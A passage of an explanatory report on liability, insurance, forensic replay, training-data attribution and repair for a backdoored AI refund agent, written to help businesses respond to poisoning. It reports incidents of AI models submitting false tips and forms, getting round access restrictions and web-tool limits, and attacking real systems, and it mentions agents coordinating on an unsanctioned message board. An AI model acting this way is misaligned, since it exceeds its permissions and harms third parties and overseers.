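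The duty to report matters because the contractor may learn of a problem before the retailer does. If another client finds a backdoor from the same traces on Monday and the contractor tells the retailer on Tuesday, the retailer can stop refunds before an attack. If the duty covers only confirmed attacks, the contractor can investigate for weeks before telling the retailer.

Reed Smith also recommends that companies secure access to the information they would need to defend themselves against a product-liability claim. The contract should therefore require the contractor to keep the traces and test results for as long as someone could bring a claim.

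These contract terms bind only the companies that sign them. A customer whose address leaks can still claim against the retailer, whatever the contractor has agreed to pay. The Product Liability Directive also bars manufacturers from using a contract to limit their liability to an injured person.

### What insurance may cover

Insurers have begun to exclude AI from ordinary policies. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, released optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could add to general liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion for policies that cover company directors and professional errors. It applies to claims arising from any use of AI.

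General liability policies cover harm to other people, so the retailer would have to claim for its own stolen money under a crime or cyber policy. Those policies often require that someone broke into a system or gave a fraudulent instruction, but here the retailer's own agent paid the refunds with a valid credential. The retailer should ask its insurer in writing, before any loss, whether the policy covers such payments.

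Specialist AI policies are also appearing, but they may not cover losses caused by a backdoor. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, began offering cover through Lloyd's of London for losses when an AI system performs below an agreed level. A backdoored agent may never fall below that level, because it can still do its ordinary work well, as the poisoned shopping agents did. A retailer buying this kind of policy should ask for it to cover losses from harmful actions as well as from falling accuracy.

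The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, combines insurance for agents with audits against its own standard. This gives deployers a reason to improve their controls, but an insurer that relies on audits can refuse to pay if the deployer later lets them lapse. Reed Smith advises companies to review their product-liability, cyber and technology-error policies together. If each insurer expects another policy to cover a loss, the company may have to pay for it while the insurers argue.

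### Dividing the $60,000

Suppose the contract caps the contractor's liability at $30,000, one year's fees, and contains an absolute warranty that the traces have no altered sessions. The retailer sues for the $60,000. In most legal systems, each side would have to prove roughly the following.

| Point in dispute | Who must prove it | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The refunds were unearned and came to $60,000 | Retailer | Order and payment records |
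| The contractor's traces contained altered sessions | Retailer | The traces and their hashes |
| Those sessions caused the refunds | Retailer | Technical tests of the model |
| The retailer could have stopped the loss sooner | Contractor | Alerts and refund logs |
| The $30,000 cap applies | Contractor | The signed contract |

The usual standard is "more likely than not", which means a probability above 50%. If the retailer meets it on each of its points, the basic calculation is:

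contractor pays = the smaller of the cap and (loss × contractor's share of the blame)

If the contractor is entirely to blame, its share is $60,000 and the cap reduces this to $30,000. If the retailer was 40% to blame because nobody was watching refunds, and the applicable law takes this into account, the contractor's share is $36,000. The cap still reduces this to $30,000, so the retailer recovers as much as it would have if it had not been at fault. But if the contract applies the cap before dividing the blame, the contractor owes only 60% of $30,000, or $18,000. The contract should therefore state whether the cap applies before or after the blame is divided.

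The result changes if nobody can show where the poison came from. Suppose the evidence suggests a 45% chance that it was in the contractor's traces, a 35% chance that it was in the downloaded model and a 20% chance that it was in a document planted in the retailer's own store. No source passes 50%, so the retailer recovers nothing, even though the poison probably came from outside the company. If better evidence raised the figure for the contractor's traces to 55%, the retailer would receive $30,000.

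Courts sometimes relax this rule. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters had carelessly fired towards the same man, who could not prove whose shot hit him. California's highest court made each hunter prove that he was not responsible. The retailer would have trouble using this exception, because it would have to show that both the contractor and the model provider had been careless, and its own document store would remain a possible source.

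The parties can avoid the problem by agreeing in advance who bears a loss when its cause is uncertain. They could require the contractor to prove that its traces were clean, or divide the loss according to how likely each possible cause is.

| Finding or contract rule | Contractor pays | Retailer bears |
|---|---|---|
| Altered traces caused the whole loss | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Retailer 40% to blame, cap applied last | $30,000 | $30,000 |
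| Retailer 40% to blame, cap applied first | $18,000 | $42,000 |
| Retailer should have stopped the refunds after one hour | $10,000 | $50,000 |
| Origin unknown, retailer must prove the cause | $0 | $60,000 |
| Origin unknown, contractor must prove its traces were clean and cannot | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Origin unknown, loss divided by probability | $27,000 | $33,000 |

If an insurance policy covered the loss with a $10,000 deductible, the retailer would lose $10,000 in every row of the table. The insurer would then usually take over the retailer's claim against the contractor and face the same problems of proof. If the policy excluded AI, the figures in the table would still apply.

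The contractor would try to recover its $30,000 share from the supplier that sold the altered traces. If the supplier had charged $8,000 for them and limited its liability to that amount, the contractor would still bear $22,000, and the supplier would pay the least of the three parties.

The cap also affects whether the contractor screens the traces at all. Suppose, as before, that screening costs $2,000 and lowers the chance of an attack by five percentage points. With a $30,000 cap, screening saves the contractor $1,500 on average, which is less than it costs. The cap would have to reach $40,000 for the contractor to break even. If the retailer could prove where the poison came from only half the time, screening would save the contractor just $1,500 on average, even with unlimited liability for a $60,000 loss. The contract should therefore require screening, and the retailer should withhold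 part of the fee until it has seen the results.

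## Investigating harm and repairing the agent

The retailer can recover part of the $60,000 only if it can show where the poisoned data came from. If the IT team clears the agent's memory and installs a new model on the evening of the attack, it stops the refunds but destroys the evidence needed to establish whether a bad trace, a planted note or a courier's web page caused them.

### The first hours

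The retailer should settle the order of work before anything goes wrong:

1. Stop every copy of the agent, including test versions that run the same model, and let staff handle refunds.
2. Revoke the agent's credentials and cancel any refunds still in the queue.
3. Copy the model file, memory, documents, skills, harness settings and logs to storage that the agent cannot change, and record a hash of each.
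4. Ask the contractor and the model provider in writing to keep the traces, test results and their own logs.
5. Find the cause by replaying the incident on the copies.
6. Repair the agent and put right what it did to customers.
7. Report the incident by the deadlines that laws and contracts set, even if the cause is still unknown.

A retailer should stop the agent first, because a fast refund attack can cost $10,000 an hour. It should then copy the agent's memory and model before cleaning or testing them. Agents can save new poisoned memories when they act on old ones, so even a test run on the live memory could alter the evidence. A retailer that uses a closed model has no model file to copy, and should ask the provider to keep that exact version available for replays.

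### How an incident can go unnoticed for months

Investigation and repair can't start until someone notices the harm. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. The model filled in the form, indicating that it might have information about a case. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the tip was marked as spam and never reached the police. They learned of it only when Anthropic told them, on 7 October according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*. The police complained of a two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip; 81 days had passed since the model sent it.

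This case did not involve poisoning. The police had the tip in their records but could not have traced it, because only Anthropic's records linked it to a model. A courier that received strange requests from the retailer's agent would have the same difficulty tracing them, so the retailer should put the agent's identifier and a contact address on everything the agent sends.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four groups of incidents. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, got around restrictions to reach data behind a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web tool. The company judged the real-world impact minimal and notified each government agency involved. It attributes most of the behaviour to Claude's persistence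 in working around obstacles instead of stopping, and is changing its training to make this less likely. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has also cut live web access for internal evaluations. That restriction works immediately, but the company will have to measure whether the new training helps.

Old records can reveal unreported incidents once an investigator knows what to look for. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* covers an earlier search for cybersecurity tests that a configuration error had connected to the open internet. In one test, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four runs. The retailer has only about 1.8 million conversations a year to search.

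The Australian gym-booking incident came to light through the press, and the Australian Signals Directorate published its notice on 11 August 2026, a day after ABC News reported the story. The directorate advises people to review an agent's actions, particularly when other companies' services or users are involved. It also tells online services to authenticate users properly and scan their own software for weaknesses. The notice attributes the incident to specification gaming but does not describe any test of that explanation. Correcting the agent would not have restored the other customer's place on the waiting list.

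### Replaying the incident with one change

Matsuoka points out that a log may not be enough to identify the cause, because backdoors, planted memories, malicious skills and prompt injections can all produce the same tool calls.

In a replay, the investigator gives a copy of the agent the recorded context, with the original date, tools and settings. The tools connect to dummy accounts that return the recorded results, so no money moves. The investigator first replays the incident unchanged to measure how often the bad action recurs, then changes one element at a time.

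| Change | If the bad action stops | If it continues |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the outside text | The text was needed, either as an injected instruction or as a backdoor's trigger | That text was not needed, unless a copy remains in memory |
| Clear the memory | Something in memory was needed, though it may have been a trigger or a genuine note | Memory was not needed, unless the outside text repeats it |
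| Swap in a trusted model | The original model's behaviour was needed, which fits a backdoor but also a weaker resistance to injection | The context is enough to cause the action, or both models share a fault |

Suppose the agent issues a bad refund in 36 of 300 unchanged replays. It never does so when the delivery note is removed. When its memory is cleared instead, it issues the refund 33 times, a difference that could easily be chance. A trusted model that receives the note never issues the refund. These results suggest a trigger in the note, but the trusted model might just be better at ignoring injected instructions. Injection is more likely if the note says to approve a refund, while a backdoor is more likely if the note contains only an odd but harmless phrase.

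The best trusted model for comparison is the original publisher's model, trained with the same recipe on traces that the contractor has re-recorded under supervision. An unrelated model differs from the suspect in many ways, so a change in behaviour proves little. If the contractor reuses the suspect traces, the trusted model could acquire the same backdoor.

Changing one element at a time can also miss a cause that appears in two places. If a courier's page and a saved note contain the same false instruction, removing either one leaves the other, so the investigator should also remove both together.

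Claude attacked real systems in the cybersecurity incidents after being told that it was in a simulation, which might have explained its behavior. In its assessment, Anthropic replayed a transcript edited to make it clearer that the situation was real, and Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions. This suggests that the belief that it was in a simulation was not the whole explanation. However, the edit may not have removed that belief completely, since the model acknowledged only a greater possibility of real harm.

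### How many replays are enough

A single replay can miss a behaviour that occurs only occasionally. If it occurs with probability *p* in each independent trial, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* trials is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

For a 95% chance, *n* must be at least ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*), or roughly 3/*p*.

| How often the behaviour occurs | Replays for a 95% chance of seeing it once |
|---|---|
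| 20% | 14 |
| 7% | 42 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

If an agent issues no bad refunds in 300 replays, its rate of bad refunds is probably below about 1%, but it may not be zero. An agent that issues them in 0.5% of replays would still issue none in 300 about 22% of the time.

Comparing two conditions can take many more replays. If the unchanged incident recurs only once in 300 replays, a second set of 300 with the memory cleared would still show no recurrence about 37% of the time if the memory had no effect. The investigator would need thousands of replays or a conversation in which the agent misbehaves more often, which could be sought among the 300 bad refunds. Replaying 30 conversations ten times each is better than replaying one 300 times, because some backdoors work only with certain requests.

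A retailer that holds the model file may be able to reproduce a run exactly. According to *AUDITA*, this requires fixed weights, a fixed random seed, a controlled environment and a server that handles one replay at a time, because processing requests together slightly changes the arithmetic. With a closed model, the retailer can only compare rates over many replays.

### Tracing harm through several agents

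If an improper refund passed through several agents, testing one of them may not reveal the cause. *AUDITA* proposes that every agent sign each message it sends and list the earlier messages it acted on. A recorder seals the messages in batches so that nobody can alter or delete one unnoticed. After an incident, the investigator defines the harm precisely, for instance as a refund with no matching return.

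The software works backwards from the harm. It first discards commands whose effects never reached the outcome, such as a refund request that the payment system refused. It then looks for a smallest set of messages *X* that would have prevented the harm if they had been different, if necessary while holding another set *W* as it was. Each message in *X* gets a grade:

responsibility = 1 / (|*X*| + |*W*|)

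A message that caused the harm alone scores 1. If two agents each ordered the refund and either order would have been enough, preventing the refund requires removing both orders, so each scores ½. The same rule would give ½ to each of the two hypothetical suppliers who sold 100 altered traces apiece, whereas the formula of Hu, Huang and colleagues gave each under 3%.

The software reruns each supposed cause before reporting it. It separately checks whether an agent broke a rule set in advance, so an agent that passed on a false order in good faith can be involved without being at fault.

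In the first test, a team of language models solved school mathematics problems, with faults planted by the researchers. Each method's error was the distance between its division of responsibility and the correct one. A language model that read the log and named a culprit had an average error of 0.589, compared with 0.159 for the version of *AUDITA* that does not see the correct answers. A method based on Shapley values, which divide credit among the members of a team, had an average error of 0.223, but it did better than *AUDITA* when the team used the weakest model.

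The second test used simulated factory incidents based on 42 public records of robot accidents. *AUDITA* divided responsibility correctly in every type of incident. In 300 accidents with no culprit, it assigned no blame, while language-model judges always named a culprit, even though the prompt allowed them to answer "NONE".

The correct answers use the same definition of responsibility that the method calculates, so these results show only that the method applies the definition accurately, not that a court would accept that definition. When the researchers kept the events the same and changed only the rules agents had to follow, the finding of fault changed in 69.8% of cases.

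The method assumes that investigators can rerun the system exactly, that agents influence one another only through recorded messages, and that nobody steals a signing key. The second assumption has already failed in practice. An investigation of the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face, cited by Goli, found that roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. On ordinary logs that nobody could rerun, *AUDITA* identified the right agent 40.8% of the time, no better than language-model judges.

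It also examines an event rather than a model, so it could establish that the retailer's refund agent broke a rule, but its record would not include the contractor's traces.

### Tracing a behaviour to training examples

To connect the refunds to particular traces, the contractor should first run a text search for the suspected trigger and for refunds without a complaint. Text search also works on very large datasets. Liu and colleagues' *OLMoTrace* (2025) takes seconds to match a model's output to identical passages in trillions of words of open training data. A match shows that the text was in the data but doesn't show that it caused the behaviour, and an exact-wording search misses paraphrases.

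Other methods estimate how much each example contributed. Pruthi and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, use almost the same calculation that Zhan and colleagues later applied to clean training:

influence of trace *z* ≈ Σ over saved versions of the model of η (*g*_z · *g*_h)

Here *g*_z and *g*_h are the gradients for the trace and the harmful action, and η is again the step size. A large positive total means training on the trace made the harmful action more likely. The contractor can calculate the total only if it saved copies of the model at different points in training.

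Grosse and colleagues (2023) applied a related method to models with up to 52 billion parameters in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*. Influence fell almost to zero when they reversed the order of key phrases, so a trace can contain the right information and still rank low. These rankings help investigators decide which traces to read first, but they are weak evidence in a dispute over $30,000.

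Retraining without the suspect traces is a stronger test, but it can mislead too. In the shopping experiment by Boisvert and colleagues, 100 altered traces were almost as effective as 200. If the contractor's data contained 200 altered traces, retraining without the 50 highest-ranked would probably leave the backdoor working because the other 150 would remain, and the 50 would wrongly appear harmless.

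Testing whole sources is safer. If ten people recorded 400 traces each, the contractor could train ten models, leaving out a different person's traces each time. This would expose one dishonest person but not two who had each altered 100 traces, because either person's altered traces would be enough to cause the harm. Training each of ten models on a different person's traces should expose both. The contractor should repeat every run with several random seeds, since the seed alone made a large difference to SilentCall's success rate.

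None of this is practical for pretraining text, which only the model provider holds and which costs too much to train on repeatedly.

### Choosing a repair

| Repair | Evidence | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the model | Removes every backdoor in the old weights | The new model learns from the same bad traces, or the cause was elsewhere |
| Return to an earlier version | Works if that version predates the poison | The earlier version contains the same backdoor |
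| Retrain the original model on cleaned data | 80 altered traces gave 1.0% attack success, compared with 97.1% for 100 | Cleaning misses too many traces, or the original model was poisoned |
| Remove the backdoor from the existing model | Attack success fell below 5% in 35 of 40 runs | A different or hidden trigger survives |

Replacing the model is the surest way to fix poisoned weights, but Matsuoka notes that it does not remove a malicious skill. Similarly, deleting a hostile email does not remove any memory the agent saved from it. The retailer therefore also has to check memory, documents, skills and settings, whichever model it installs.

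Returning to an earlier version of the agent is the quickest option. That version may be compromised even if it worked well for months, so the retailer should test it on the requests that led to the bad refunds before using it. Restoring a full backup can also bring back a memory that an attacker planted, along with the old model.

Retraining should start from the original downloaded model, because adding clean examples to the poisoned model is cheaper but does not reliably remove a backdoor. The contractor should discard everything from a suspect source, not just the traces it recognises as bad. The table's figures come from agents trained with different amounts of poisoned data, not from an agent retrained after cleaning.

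Targeted removal has the narrowest evidence, because Huang and colleagues tested only one model. An investigation does give the contractor examples of the trigger at work, which they lacked before. Kaneko's argument about learning a trigger rule from labelled examples then becomes useful, because the 300 bad refunds and thousands of ordinary ones could help reveal the rule. The contractor could then train the model to respond normally when the trigger appears. But the attacker may have planted a second trigger, and the *Sleeper Agents* experiments suggest that such training may only sharpen the model's recognition of the first.

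For a refund agent, it is usually best to retrain a fresh copy from the original developer on traces from verified sources. Targeted removal makes sense only when no clean starting point exists. After either repair, the retailer should run at least 300 replays of the bad refunds, with some variations in wording and date, before the agent resumes drafting refunds for staff.

### Who must be told

| Incident | Whom the retailer should tell | Whether it is a legal duty |
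|---|---|---|
| Bad refunds, no data leaked | Contractor, insurer and police | Usually only under a contract or policy |
| Customers' addresses leaked in the EU | Data-protection authority, and customers if the risk to them is high | Yes, unless a risk to people is unlikely |
| Serious harm from a high-risk AI system in the EU | The system's provider and the national authority | Yes, once the high-risk rules apply |
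| An agent acts on another company's systems | That company | It depends on the harm and the contract |

The EU's data-protection law gives a company 72 hours after learning of a leak to notify the authority. If the contractor discovers the leak while handling data for the retailer, the contractor must tell the retailer without undue delay.

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents involving high-risk systems, such as a death or serious damage to property. The reports go to national authorities (A&O Shearman, *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*, 2025) and are meant to provide an early warning (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission closes consultation on draft guidance on Article 73*). This duty will probably have little effect until the postponed high-risk rules apply, on 2 December 2027 at the earliest (Cuatrecasas,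 *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). Even then, it is unlikely to cover a refund agent.

Anthropic's disclosures led the White House to demand reports from AI developers (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). The immediate cause was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman cited in Gold's (2026) *Trump AI directive sparks questions*. The government's AI task force warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). It has since urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, which would reduce the legal risk of reporting for developers. The White House's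 demand is aimed at AI laboratories, so the retailer would still report a leak under ordinary state laws, many of which cover bank details or identity numbers but not a home address alone.

The retailer will often have to report before it knows the cause. EU data-protection law lets it send information in stages, so the first report can describe what the agent did, who was affected and how the retailer stopped it. If the retailer blames the contractor's traces in that report and the replays later point to its own document store, the contractor can use the report against it.
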